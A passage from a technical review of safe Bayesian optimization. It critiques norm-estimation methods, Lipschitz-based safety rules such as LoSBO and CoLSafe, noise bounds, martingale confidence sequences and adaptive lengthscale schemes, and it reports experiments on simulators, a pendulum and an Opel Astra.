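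Their theorem assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of the random functions. This is demanding, since even a function that resembled the random ones would have a norm above their average about half the time. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that one can construct functions that violate the assumption. They also use a neural network to predict the norm, which can still give a reasonable B when the random functions' norms are too small, but the theorem then gives no real guarantee.

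*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, a 2025 paper by the same three researchers and Krishnan, replaces the average with a high value from the sorted list. In each round, the algorithm estimates B as follows.

1. Generate m random functions, each a sum of about 500 bumps. Place the first bumps at the inputs already tried, with weights that make the function match the measurements up to noise. Place the others at random, with random weights between −1 and 1.
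2. Compute the norms of these functions and sort them.
3. Discard the r largest norms and take the next one as B. If a neural network's separate estimate is higher, use that instead. The guarantee doesn't depend on the network.

The key assumption is that the true norm behaves like one more draw from the same distribution as the random norms. Let q be the value that such a draw exceeds with probability γ. B can fall below q only if at most r of the m random norms exceed q. The number that do follows a binomial distribution, so the algorithm chooses the largest r for which

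Σᵢ₌₀ʳ (m choose i) γⁱ (1 − γ)^(m−i) ≤ κ.

This uses the scenario approach, which replaces an unknown constraint with random samples of it. With confidence 1 − κ over the random functions, B is then at least the true norm with probability 1 − γ.

The algorithm discards at least one norm. For r = 1, the sum simplifies to the paper's condition on the number of samples,

(1 − γ)^(m−1) (1 + γ(m − 1)) ≤ κ.

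For γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, the smallest m that satisfies the condition is 64, which makes B the second-largest of the 64 norms. In the experiments, the team used m = 1,000, which lets the algorithm discard about 78 norms and puts B near the 92nd percentile.

This estimate is much tighter than PACSBO's, which uses Hoeffding's inequality. The Hoeffding margin is proportional to the range of possible norms, which can reach 500 in the 2025 setup. With 1,000 random functions and 90% confidence, the margin alone could be about 19.

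Theorem 3 combines the estimate with the standard bound. With confidence 1 − κ, every input the algorithm tries in any round is safe with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ). The team's settings of γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 give a lower bound of 89.1%, which is low for hardware that must not fail. A stricter γ of 0.01 would raise the bound to 98% and need only about 660 random functions, so computing time doesn't rule it out.

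### Two gaps in the safety proof

The first gap is in the noise term of β. The paper computes the posterior with noise variance σ², where σ is the size of the noise, but uses the formula for β that goes with a noise variance of σ. For σ = 0.01 and k(x, x) = 1, the paper's noise term after one measurement is 0.37, while the standard bound's is 4.3. If f is zero everywhere, so that B = 0 is correct, the paper's band misses f at the measured input about 71% of the time instead of at most 1%. Setting B well above the function's norm can hide the error, but using the standard bound's noise term removes it.

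The second gap is in the rule for updating B between rounds. The algorithm as printed keeps the old value whenever the new estimate is smaller, so B can never fall. Since B starts at infinity, it would stay infinite and the search would never begin. The proofs instead take the smaller of the two values, which is almost certainly the intended rule and matches the team's plots, where the estimate tightens as data accumulate.

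But if B can only fall, a single estimate that is too low leaves B too low in all later rounds. If each estimate is too low with probability γ, the smaller of two can be too low with probability up to 2γ, yet the proof treats it as no more likely to be wrong than either alone. With γ = 0.1, the guarantee may be empty after ten rounds. The real risk is probably much lower, because successive estimates share most of their data. Letting B only rise from its first finite estimate would avoid the problem, since a valid B would stay valid, but new data could then never narrow the band by lowering B. Another repair is to divide γ and κ evenly among the rounds, which takes about 3,100 random functions per round for 30 rounds.

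### Tests on functions, simulators and a pendulum

The team tested the estimate on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, using a Matérn kernel with a lengthscale of 0.1. The estimate was too low for two of them (1%), while the theorem allows 10%. The test was favourable because the functions were sums of randomly placed bumps, much like the random functions that produce B, and because the measurements came from the whole domain, whereas a safe search only measures inside the safe set. In the 2021 lengthscale experiments, test functions made of bumps also failed to show problems that appeared with functions constructed another way.

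On a test function of norm 5, SafeOpt with B = 25 did not find the optimum in the available trials, and with B = 1 it tried unsafe inputs. The new algorithm, which estimates B from data, found the optimum without a safety violation. It also used separate norms for small parts of the domain, which speeds up exploration, so the estimate of B only partly explains the result.

The simulator tests covered six standard control tasks. In each, the team trained a policy by reinforcement learning, changed the physics, and let the algorithm tune a constant correction to the policy's actions:

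| Task | Numbers to tune | Change to the physics |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 1 | Engine power cut from 0.015 to 0.013 |
| Cart pole | 1 | Pole lengthened from 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Swimmer | 2 | Two body links lengthened from 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Lunar lander | 2 | Wind of 3 m/s |
| Half cheetah | 6 | Back link thickened from 0.046 to 0.066 |
| Ant | 8 | Leg joint thickened from 0.08 to 0.18 |

The algorithm improved the reward in all six tasks without violating the constraint. SafeOpt often violated it when given a small norm, for example by crashing the lander, and mostly explored little or stopped early when given a large one. In the two largest tasks, SafeOpt hardly explored even with a small norm, because its grid over the whole domain was too coarse.

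On hardware, the algorithm tuned two controller gains for a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm keeps upright. It started from one safe pair of gains and improved the controller over 30 iterations, all of them safe. The method can therefore run on a real machine, but one successful run is little evidence of whether the probability of a fully safe run is 89% or 50%.

### Is the true norm one more random draw?

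The safety theorem depends on this assumption, and the noiseless case shows what it involves. In that case, each random function is the interpolant s plus a random remainder that is zero at the measured inputs. By the orthogonality used earlier, the function's squared norm is ‖s‖² plus the squared norm of the remainder. The measured values affect only ‖s‖².

The average size of the second term has a simple formula. If each random function has N bumps in total, t of them at measured inputs, and the other weights are uniform between −a and a, the expected squared norm of the remainder is

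(N − t) · (a²/3) · (average posterior variance over the domain).

With N = 500, a = 1, five measurements and an average variance of 0.5, this is about 82, so the remainder typically has a norm of about 9. Doubling a doubles this norm, whatever the measurements were. The method therefore estimates the visible part of the function from data, but the user sets the scale of the unseen part by choosing N and a. These two numbers serve much of the purpose of the guessed B.

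The team argues that its settings cover a broad range of functions, with norms of up to 500. A norm of 500 would require 500 bumps at the same place, all with the largest possible weight. Before any measurements, a typical random function has a norm of about 13. Suppose the true function is mild inside the safe set but has a norm of 40 because it drops steeply outside. The random functions would almost never include one like it, so B would be too small.

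Such functions are common in control. The team expects large norms specifically in unsafe regions, citing a system whose state is multiplied by a constant at every step. The state decays if the constant is 0.9999 and grows without limit if it is 1.0001, so a tiny change in a parameter can cause a large change in reward. The team uses this example to argue for local norms, but it is also a reason not to use random functions whose bumps are spread evenly over safe and unsafe regions.

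The paper acknowledges that the assumption implies a "sampling oracle", which nobody has in practice, and that drawing random functions imposes a prior on f, so the setting is essentially Bayesian. It defends the approach by pointing out that SafeOpt's fixed B also restricts which functions are possible and cannot adapt to data. This is a fair argument for using the method, since a B informed by measurements is often better than an arbitrary one. But the resulting guarantee, like Theorem 3.7 of Capone and colleagues, averages over an artificial population instead of covering the machine at hand.

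### Extrapolating the growth of the norm

Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm without using random functions. As measurements become denser, the interpolant's norm rises towards the true norm, so if the rate is known, one can extrapolate to the limit. An earlier heuristic assumed exponential growth, but Wenzel and colleagues derive the form of the growth from approximation theory.

The theory applies to kernels whose RKHS is a Sobolev space of finite smoothness τ, such as Matérn kernels. Let h be the fill distance, the largest distance from any point in the domain to the nearest measurement. If f is smoother than membership in the RKHS requires, the norm of the unseen part shrinks at least as fast as a power of h. Mathematicians call this faster convergence superconvergence. The converse also holds (Theorem 2), so the rate can be used to determine how much extra smoothness f has.

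The first algorithm computes ‖s‖² on increasingly dense grids, fits the curve c − c′h^b to the results, and returns √c. For example, the function sin(2πx) on [−1, 1] has a true norm of 4.499 under the exponential kernel with θ = 1, by the formula from the start of this section. Interpolants on evenly spaced grids of 9, 17 and 33 points have norms of 4.04, 4.38 and 4.47. The curve through the three squared norms gives an estimate of 4.50.

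An accurate estimate of ‖f‖ is useful because, for noise-free data, the half-width of the error bound is σ(x)·√(‖f‖² − ‖s‖²), which depends only on the part of the norm not captured by the interpolant s. With 33 points, the estimated norm gives a scaling factor of about 0.54, compared with 4.5 if ‖s‖² is not subtracted.

The second algorithm aims for an upper bound. It uses nested grids, fits a power of h to the norm of the change from each interpolant to the next, and sums the resulting geometric series to account for all later changes. Wenzel and colleagues tested both algorithms on 16 combinations of function and Matérn kernel with known finite norms, using up to 513 points. The first was accurate to about 0.1% but slightly too low in three cases. The second was accurate to about 0.5%. They report that the second algorithm always gave an upper bound, but their table contains one exception.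 For sin(2πx) under the exponential kernel, the result is 4.49873 and the true norm is 4.49880. The shortfall is negligible, but it confirms that a curve fitted to finitely many points gives an estimate, not a guaranteed bound. They acknowledge that their algorithms are partly heuristic for this reason, and compare this to applying the central limit theorem to a finite sample.

They also estimated the norm of a predictive controller for a chemical reactor, obtaining 45.96. They then fitted an interpolant to 50 random points, and its error stayed within the resulting bound at all 10,000 points of a grid. This supports using the bound for that controller, but it is only a weak check of the norm estimate, because the bound covers the worst function with a given norm and can hold for a particular function even when B is too small.

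The method has strict requirements:

- **No noise.** Small errors in closely spaced measurements can inflate the interpolant's norm, as in the example with f = 0.
- **A finitely smooth kernel.** The squared-exponential kernel is excluded because mathematicians have not yet proved equally sharp convergence results for it.
- **Extra smoothness.** A function that only just belongs to the RKHS may approach its limit too slowly for the fitted curve to be reliable. If f is outside the RKHS, the interpolant's norm grows without limit, which Wenzel and colleagues say is easy to detect.
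- **Dense data.** The tests with two inputs used up to 6,561 points, and the number needed rises steeply with each further input.
- **Safe access everywhere.** The grids cover the whole domain, including any regions where a physical experiment would be dangerous.

The reactor controller meets the access requirement because a computer finds each function value by solving an optimization problem, which damages nothing. A robot that has to discover its safe gains by trying them does not meet it, because the algorithm would need measurements at unsafe gains to estimate the norm, and it needs the norm to rule those gains out.

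## Safety bounds that do not depend on the kernel

Fiedler and colleagues concluded in 2024 that safety should not depend on a function's RKHS norm, because engineers can rarely bound it. They argue that every assumption behind a safety guarantee should be clear to practitioners and clearly connected to what they already know about the application.

Their alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), determines which inputs are safe without using the GP. It uses the GP only to choose which safe input to try next.

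### The LoSBO rule

The user supplies the Lipschitz constant L, the slope limit that the original SafeOpt also used, and a noise bound E, which limits the error in any single measurement. After measuring y at x, LoSBO adds x′ to the safe set if

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

This is the original SafeOpt rule with y − E in place of the lower edge of the GP band. Inputs never leave the safe set.

The proof is by induction. The starting inputs are safe by assumption. The noise is at most E, so f(x) is at least y − E. Between x and x′, f can fall by at most L·d(x, x′), so f(x′) is at least y − E − L·d(x, x′). The rule adds x′ only if this bound is at least h, so every input it adds is safe, and therefore every trial is safe. If L and E are valid, this guarantee is deterministic, with no failure probability δ.

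For example, let h = 0, L = 2 and E = 0.05, and suppose the first measurement is 1.0 at input 0. The true value there is at least 0.95, so f cannot fall below 0 within 0.95/2 = 0.475 of that input. LoSBO therefore certifies all inputs from −0.475 to 0.475. If it next measures 0.9 at input 0.4, the certified range extends to 0.4 + 0.425 = 0.825. If it measures 0.3 there instead, the range extends only to 0.525.

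LoSBO then chooses the next input from the safe set as SafeOpt does, using the GP band. A bad kernel can make this choice inefficient but not unsafe. Users may therefore refit the lengthscale after every trial or change β during the search.

Fiedler and colleagues point out that the proof also works under weaker assumptions. The noise bound can vary with the input and over time. Any increasing function of distance that starts at zero can replace L·d(x, x′), so the proof also covers functions that are too steep at some points to have a Lipschitz constant.

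They also suggest setting E to twice the true noise bound. With the exact bound, LoSBO may try an input whose true value is barely above the threshold, and noise can push the measurement below it. The trial is safe, but it looks like a violation and may trigger an emergency stop. Doubling E prevents these false alarms but makes the steps smaller.

### Comparison with SafeOpt

Fiedler and colleagues compared LoSBO with Real-β-SafeOpt, their name for SafeOpt with β computed from a valid bound instead of guessed. They generated three classes of 100 functions, all with one input and an RKHS norm of 10. Two classes contained squared-exponential functions, one built from an orthonormal basis and the other from bumps, and the third contained Matérn functions built from bumps. Each algorithm ran 10,000 times per function, with 20 trials per run and uniform noise between −0.01 and 0.01.

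Real-β-SafeOpt received the true norm and δ = 0.01. LoSBO used E = 0.02 and β = 2. Both received an L 10% above the steepest slope of the true function on a fine grid.

The score took the function's value at the input the algorithm considered best and measured its height above the safety threshold, as a percentage of the true maximum's height above the threshold. LoSBO scored higher than SafeOpt on all three classes of function. For squared-exponential functions, the paper reports that LoSBO had an average final score of 90.9% and no violations, and that 0.018% of its searches never started. SafeOpt scored 82.5% with the correct norm and 76.7% with twice that norm. With β fixed at 2, which led to the violations described earlier, SafeOpt scored 88.8%.

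The comparison probably understates what SafeOpt can do, because the GP's noise variance λ was set to 0.01, although the noise never exceeded 0.01 in size. With a signal variance of 1, SafeOpt's band has a half-width of about 1.04 at an input measured once, while LoSBO subtracts only 0.02. Setting λ to 0.0001 would have reduced the half-width to about 0.15 and kept the bound valid. LoSBO would still have subtracted less, but SafeOpt would less often have failed to start.

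When the Matérn lengthscale in the GP was four times too long, Real-β-SafeOpt tried unsafe inputs. Fiedler and colleagues report violations in 12.57% of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. The two figures cannot both be right, since an average cannot exceed the worst case, but either is far above the permitted 1%. LoSBO's guarantee was unaffected because L and E were still valid. A lengthscale of one fifth of the true value slowed both algorithms more. Using a squared-exponential GP with the same lengthscale for Matérn functions made almost no difference.

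All these runs used a valid L, which the researchers could compute because they knew the function. A wrong L is as dangerous as a wrong norm. If the true Lipschitz constant in the earlier example were 4 instead of 2, f could fall to −0.65 at 0.4, an input that LoSBO classifies as safe.

### More inputs, and a test car

SafeOpt and LoSBO need a grid of candidate inputs to find potential expanders, which becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions. To avoid this, Fiedler and colleagues propose a variant, LoS-GP-UCB, that drops the expanders and maximizers. Each measurement y certifies that a ball of radius (y − E − h)/L around its input is safe, and the safe set is the union of these balls. The algorithm searches each ball for the input with the highest μ(x) + βσ(x), using local optimization from several starting points, and then evaluates the best input found across all the balls.

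On 100 one-dimensional Matérn functions, LoS-GP-UCB did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than Real-β-SafeOpt. The researchers also tested it on standard functions with two and six inputs and on a Gaussian bump with ten, but there they compared it only with random search, a weak baseline.

*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari et al., 2025) extended LoSBO to several safety constraints and used it to tune the steering controller of an Opel Astra. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its planned path. After a simulated 1-metre disturbance, its yaw rate (how fast it turns about its vertical axis) had to stay below 0.2 radians per second. The algorithm tries a controller setting only if earlier measurements certify that it will meet both constraints.

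The team chose the Lipschitz constants using simulations and expert knowledge. With one adjustable parameter, the controller improved by 70% in 15 iterations. A second run with three parameters improved on its own starting point by about 28% in 13 iterations. Neither run violated a constraint.

These results show that engineers can use the method on a real vehicle, but they are weak evidence that it is safer than SafeOpt, which also had no violations in the team's simulations, with 100 runs per setting. Communication errors produced some false measurements during the car tests, and Menn and colleagues conclude that the method was robust to them. The proof does not cover such errors, because a reading that is too high by more than E can lead the method to certify an unsafe setting.

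The team's better argument is that LoSBO allows the hyperparameters to be refitted during a search, because its safe set does not use the GP. The team cites two earlier applications in which refitting them during a SafeOpt search led to safety violations.

### Is a Lipschitz constant easier to know than a norm?

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* objects that LoSBO replaces one unknown, the norm, with two, the noise bound and the Lipschitz constant L. It adds that neither is known in practice and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. Stenger and colleagues agree that finding an upper bound on L is not trivial.

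The objection is right about estimation. The steepest slope between measured inputs is only a lower bound on L, just as the norm of an interpolant is only a lower bound on ‖f‖. Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating L during a safe search because the measurements needed for the estimate would already have to be safe.

In support of using L, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. They leave practitioners to judge case by case whether the result is credible. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, also consider L more intuitive than a norm bound. Dominik Baumann also co-wrote the paper that raises the objection, but the two positions are compatible because L can be easy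 to interpret and still hard to estimate.

A Lipschitz bound is also the weaker assumption. Under a squared-exponential kernel, every function with norm at most B has a Lipschitz constant of at most B√v/ℓ, so knowing the kernel and B gives a valid L. But some functions with a valid L have no valid B. For example, |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but is not in the squared-exponential RKHS.

How much this helps depends on the application. If f is a temperature and the input is heating power, physics may give a good limit on the slope. If f is a controller's performance score, its slope can become extreme at the stability boundary. Exploring that boundary in a simulator avoids damage, but the resulting L is only as reliable as the simulator. For the yaw-rate constraint, Menn and colleagues used L = 3 in their simulation study and 1.5 on the car. Halving L doubles the distance each measurement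 certifies, so choosing L still takes a lot of judgement, even when the constant is interpretable.

### The cost of one global slope limit

L must be at least as large as the function's steepest slope, so LoSBO takes small steps even where the function is flat. Suppose f stays near 1.0 for a distance of 10 from the starting input and then drops with a slope of 20. With L = 20, h = 0 and E = 0.05, each measurement certifies a distance of at most 0.95/20 = 0.0475, so reaching the drop takes at least 210 steps. With L = 2, about 21 would be enough. A large L is more restrictive in higher dimensions. In three dimensions, making L ten times larger makes the volume of the certified ball a thousand times smaller.

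This limitation applied to the car simulations. The yaw-rate constraint measures how far the yaw rate is below 0.2, so the constraint value can never exceed 0.2. With E = 0.1 and L = 3, one measurement can certify settings at most 0.033 away, in a space where each parameter has a range of 1.

An engineer who can state a smaller L for a region can use it for pairs of inputs in that region. Tokmak and colleagues use local RKHS norms in PACSBO for the same reason. But the engineer then has to know where the steep regions are.

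LoSBO also has no exploration guarantee. SafeOpt's proof does not carry over, because narrowing the GP band does not enlarge LoSBO's safe set. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO explores badly on some pathological functions, although they saw no such case. They argue that users can adjust β if exploration is poor. Adjusting β helps only if users notice the problem, and users may not know that a better safe region exists.

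A Lipschitz method can guarantee a near-optimal result. Baumann and colleagues prove this for CoLSafe, which replaces the GP with a weighted average of all measurements within a distance w of the input. The half-width of its error bound is L·w plus a noise term that shrinks as nearby measurements accumulate. If the set of candidate inputs is finite, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe, the search stops after finitely many trials, and the result is within 2b of the best value that the search can safely reach. The user chooses the accuracy b, which must be greater than L·w.

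In a simulation with a seven-joint robot arm, CoLSafe's safe set stopped growing within 60 iterations, and the team found that it explored much faster than SafeOpt. With the settings used, L = 1.75 and w = 0.5, the theorem allows a loss of at least 1.75 in the units of the reward. A smaller w would tighten the guarantee but require more measurements.

CoLSafe does not need a hard noise bound, but its noise term is large when there are few nearby measurements. With noise between −0.05 and 0.05, 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, the term is about 0.32 after one measurement. It takes about 50 nearby measurements to fall below LoSBO's noise allowance of 0.05, even without counting L·w.

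### Noise without a hard limit

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no finite E makes LoSBO's guarantee deterministic. The user can instead choose E so that the noise is unlikely to exceed it during the search. This bound only needs to be one-sided, because only errors that make an input look safer than it is can cause a violation. For 50 trials and a total failure probability of 1%, E has to be about 3.5 standard deviations.

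Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, obtain a limit for any noise distribution that the user can simulate, including distributions with heavy tails and noise that depends on the input. Before trial t, their method draws m random noise values and uses the largest absolute value as the limit. For a single measured function, m has to satisfy

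(1 − ν)^m ≤ 6κ/(π²t²).

Then, with confidence 1 − κ over the random draws, each trial has at most a probability ν of exceeding the limit. With the team's settings of ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, this guarantee requires 71 draws for the first trial and 158 for the hundredth.

The proof then treats this per-trial risk as if it applied to the whole search. If each trial can exceed its limit with probability 10%, the chance that none of 30 trials does so could be as low as 4%. The real risk is smaller than this suggests, because the error bound holds as long as the sum of the squared noise values stays below the sum of the squared limits. Dividing ν by the number of trials would fix the proof, but would require up to about 4,300 draws per trial for 30 trials.

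Tokmak and colleagues put these limits into a GP band, so their method still needs the kernel and the norm. With the correction, the same limits could serve as E in LoSBO. In their heavy-tailed example, the standard band led to a violation and the new one did not. However, the standard band was at a severe disadvantage because it assumed a noise size of R = 0.00001, when the actual noise at an input of 0.5 had a standard deviation of about 0.11.

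### A confidence set that allows for a wrong prior

Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020), in *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes*, keep the GP in the error bound but do not assume that its prior is right. They assume only that the noise is Gaussian with a known variance λ and that f belongs to a class of functions that the user must specify.

For two functions g and f, the likelihood ratio is the probability density of the measurements under g divided by their density under f. Let R(f) be the average of this ratio over functions g drawn from the GP prior. Before any data, R(f) = 1. Each new measurement y multiplies the ratio for a given g by p\_g(y)/p\_f(y), where p\_g and p\_f are the densities of y under g and f. If f is the true function, y is drawn from p\_f, so the expected value of this factor is ∫ p\_g(y) dy = 1. The expected next value of R(f)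 therefore equals its current value, which makes R(f) a martingale.

By Ville's inequality, a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 has probability at most α of ever reaching 1/α. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − α, the set of functions with R(f) < 1/α contains the true function after every trial. This holds for any kernel and any rule that chooses the next input from past data. Neiswanger and Ramdas call the sequence of these sets a confidence sequence.

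For Gaussian noise, R(f) < 1/α is equivalent to

Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²/λ < 2 ln(1/α) + ln det(I + K/λ) + yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y.

The left side measures how badly f fits the data, and the kernel appears only on the right. A wrong kernel therefore changes how much misfit the set allows, whereas in an ordinary GP it can also make the posterior mean less accurate.

With one measurement of 1.0, λ = 0.01, α = 0.05 and a signal variance of 1, the confidence set for f at that input runs from 0.66 to 1.34, while the ordinary 95% band runs from 0.79 to 1.19. If the prior is right, robustness makes the interval about 75% wider, although part of the extra width is needed to keep the set valid after every trial. If the user instead sets the signal variance to 0.01 when the correct value is 1, the ordinary band runs from 0.36 to 0.64 and misses the true value of f. The confidence set runs from 0.25 to 1.75 and contains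 it.

### What it assumes away from the data

The inequality involves f only at the measured inputs. Elsewhere, f could take any value, so the user has to restrict the class of functions, for example by bounding the RKHS norm or the Lipschitz constant. Neiswanger and Ramdas argue that this is less demanding than choosing a prior, because the user does not have to say which functions in the class are more likely.

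Adding a Lipschitz constant L gives a safety rule that remains valid under any kernel. If L = 2 and the threshold is 0, the lower limit of 0.66 in the example certifies inputs up to 0.33 away. With the badly chosen signal variance, the lower limit is 0.25, so the rule certifies inputs only up to about 0.12 away, but it remains valid.

In their experiments, Neiswanger and Ramdas restrict the functions indirectly by replacing the prior in R(f), the ratio of prior to posterior density, with one whose signal variance is larger by a factor of 1 + γ. As γ approaches 0, the set allows arbitrarily wiggly functions, and for very large γ it becomes the ordinary posterior band. They use γ = 0.01.

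This choice makes the guarantee depend on the kernel again. On a fixed grid of n inputs, R(f) no longer starts at 1, so Ville's inequality bounds the failure probability by

α · (1 + γ)^(−n/2) · exp( γS / (2(1 + γ)) ),

where S is the squared RKHS norm of the interpolant through the function's values on the grid. The bound is at most α only if S is no larger than about n. With 20 inputs, α = 0.05 and an interpolant of norm 25, it is almost 100%, which is no guarantee at all. A badly wrong lengthscale can easily produce such a norm.

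The simulations illustrate the method but do not measure its coverage. Neiswanger and Ramdas drew one function from a squared-exponential GP with a lengthscale of 1 and a signal variance of 1.5, then modelled it with a lengthscale of 3 and a signal variance of 1. The noise variance was 0.1 and the inputs were random. The ordinary 95% band was overconfident after three measurements and remained so. The confidence sequence was very wide at first and narrowed as data accumulated, but it still contained the function.

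In a test of finding a function's minimum, a search using an ordinary GP with a wrong prior kept measuring near input 10, while a search using the confidence sequence found the minimum near −3. With the right prior, both searches found the minimum, but the one using the ordinary GP found it sooner.

The method does not protect against noise that is larger than assumed, and the confidence sequence sometimes did not contain the true function in that case. Neiswanger and Ramdas propose raising R(f) to the power 0.75, which removed the visible failures in their example. But R(f)^0.75 < 20 means R(f) < 54, so this is equivalent to lowering α from 5% to 1.8%. It widens the set somewhat but provides no guarantee when the noise variance is wrong.

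## Can exploration data correct a wrong hyperparameter?

All the safety guarantees so far depend on a value the user supplies before the search, such as a shortest lengthscale, a norm bound or a Lipschitz constant. It would be more convenient to start from a guess and correct it with measurements. This works in Bayesian optimization without safety constraints, where several algorithms provably approach the optimum even if their initial hyperparameters are wrong. These results don't carry over to safety, because measurements sometimes reveal that a lengthscale is too long only after the search has tried an input that a valid band would have excluded. Measurements also can't rule out the need for a shorter lengthscale.

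### Shrinking the lengthscales over time

Unconstrained optimizers are usually designed for low regret, the total reward lost by trying inputs other than the best one. A no-regret algorithm's average regret per trial tends to zero. GP-UCB, a standard example, always tries the input where the confidence band's upper edge is highest. If its lengthscale is too long, it can settle on a local optimum and never try inputs elsewhere.

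A-GP-UCB (Berkenkamp et al., 2019) avoids this by gradually enlarging the set of functions it considers. After t trials, it uses the lengthscales θ₀/g(t) and the norm bound b(t)·g(t)^d·B₀, where θ₀ and B₀ are initial guesses, d is the number of inputs, and g and b start at 1 and grow without limit. The factor b(t) corrects for a B₀ that was too small. The set eventually includes the true function, and continues to include it because each new set contains the previous ones.

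Their Theorem 1 bounds the total regret after t trials, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

2B · max( g⁻¹(θ₀/θ), b⁻¹(B/B₀) ) + β √(C t I),

where θ and B are the true lengthscale and norm bound, I is the information gain ½ ln det(I + K/λ) and C depends only on the noise. With several inputs, θ₀/θ is the largest ratio in any dimension. The first part counts the trials until g and b are large enough and charges each one 2B, the most that a single trial can lose. The second part is the usual regret of GP-UCB with a valid band.

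Suppose the initial lengthscale is 1, the true one is 0.1 and the norm guess is adequate. With g(t) = ln t, one of the schedules the paper suggests, g reaches the required factor of 10 only after e¹⁰, or about 22,000, trials. A faster schedule gets there sooner but later makes the band wider than necessary, which causes needless exploration. For a squared-exponential kernel with one input, the regret bound supports the no-regret guarantee only if g grows more slowly than about t^(1/3). With g(t) = t^0.3, g reaches 10 after about 2,200 trials.

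In practice, Berkenkamp and colleagues' algorithm shrinks the lengthscales further when the estimated regret falls below a reference such as t^0.9. In one test, they gave it a norm guess of 0.25 for functions of norm 4 and a lengthscale ten times too long, and it still found near-optimal inputs. Ordinary GP-UCB with the same norm guess did not, even with the correct lengthscale.

An earlier method, from Wang and de Freitas (2014), *Theoretical Analysis of Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Gaussian Process Hyper-Parameters*, requires more knowledge because the user must know a lower limit for the lengthscales. The algorithm fits the lengthscales between this limit and an upper one. If the posterior variance is below a threshold, such as the noise variance, at five trials in a row, the algorithm reduces the upper limit, for example by half, but never below the lower limit. Berkenkamp and colleagues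 tested a version without the lower limit and found that it kept exploring and never settled on good inputs.

The lower limit is the valuable part of this method for safety because, with a matching norm bound, it is enough to make the band valid from the first trial.

### Balancing and discarding candidates

A-GP-UCB never returns to a longer lengthscale, so it keeps widening its band even after the band contains the true function. Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne (2024), in *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters*, instead keep a list of candidate lengthscales. The list starts with θ₀, and the algorithm gradually adds shorter lengthscales, dividing by e^(1/d) each time. All the candidates share the same data.

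1. For each candidate, compute the theoretical regret bound for the number of trials it has directed so far, plus one. Select the candidate with the smallest value.
2. Try the input where that candidate's upper edge is highest.
3. Discard candidates whose results are inconsistent with a valid band.

The third step uses the fact that a valid band's highest upper edge is at least the maximum of f. The maximum therefore exceeds the value at the chosen input by at most the band's full width there. Averaging this bound over all the trials chosen using one candidate gives an upper limit on the maximum. If the trials chosen using another candidate have a higher average value than this limit, after an allowance for noise, the first candidate's band must have been wrong.

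Ziomek and colleagues compare the resulting regret bound with that of an algorithm that knows the best lengthscale. After T trials, A-GP-UCB's bound is larger than that algorithm's by a factor of order g(T)^d, and theirs by a factor of order d·ln g(T). With five inputs and g(T) = 10, g(T)^d is 100,000 and d·ln g(T) is about 12. The comparison leaves out factors that don't grow with T, and one of them can be large. The term (θ₀/θ)^d · d · ln(θ₀/θ) in their Theorem 4.1 is about 460 for two inputs and an initial lengthscale ten times too long. Their bound may therefore be smaller than A-GP-UCB's only in very long searches.

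The experiments are better evidence that the method helps in practice. It outperformed A-GP-UCB, as well as fitting or sampling the lengthscale, on a five-input test function with uneven smoothness and on two materials-design problems. Both adaptive algorithms used g(t) proportional to √t for large t, which grows too fast for A-GP-UCB's regret guarantee to hold. But that restriction is also part of the argument for the new method, whose results hardly changed when the team varied the exponent of t from 0.25 to 0.75.

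The same idea extends to lists of priors with different kernels. *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Unknown Prior* (2024) describes an algorithm that picks the input and prior that together give the highest upper confidence bound. The algorithm discards a prior when the sum of that prior's prediction errors grows too large.

Sandberg and Haghir Chehreghani (2025), in *Adaptive Prior Selection in Gaussian Process Bandits with Thompson Sampling*, tested this rule on functions drawn from one of six kernels. Over 500 trials, it eliminated at most one kernel on average. In each round, the rule can discard only the prior that chose the input, so it may never test a prior with pessimistic predictions. The rule also chose one rough Matérn kernel in more than 96% of trials, because that kernel's band was the widest away from the data.

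Sandberg and Haghir Chehreghani had more success with a method that draws a prior from the posterior distribution over priors, draws a function from that prior's GP posterior, and evaluates the point where the function is highest. This method used the true kernel in 63% of trials, compared with about 17% for the elimination methods, and its regret was close to that of an algorithm that knew the true kernel. They also prove a regret bound, correcting errors in earlier proofs, under the assumption that the true prior comes from a known hyperprior.

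The method identified periodic and linear functions easily but often confused the squared-exponential, rational quadratic and Matérn kernels. This hardly affected its regret. The confusion would be more serious in safe exploration, because kernels that make similar predictions near the data can give very different confidence bands at untried inputs.

### Why a regret guarantee is not a safety guarantee

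During A-GP-UCB's first phase, the band may not contain the true function. For an ordinary optimizer in the example with g(t) = t^0.3, this phase adds at most 2,200 · 2B to the total regret, which becomes negligible per trial as the search goes on. But SafeOpt would use the same band to decide which inputs are safe, so any of those 2,200 trials could damage the machine, and later trials can't make up for that damage.

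A-GP-UCB also adjusts the lengthscale in the wrong direction for safety. It starts with a long lengthscale (the diameter of the whole domain in the paper's algorithm) and shortens it. A safe search would have to start with the shortest plausible lengthscale and lengthen it only when the data justified it. The regret theorems don't provide a test for when lengthening is safe.

Another problem is that these algorithms discover their mistakes by trying inputs that SafeOpt would exclude. A candidate with a short lengthscale has a wide band far from the data. The band's upper edge is high there, so the algorithm tries those inputs, which is how it finds a peak that a smoother model missed. SafeOpt would exclude them because the band's lower edge is low.

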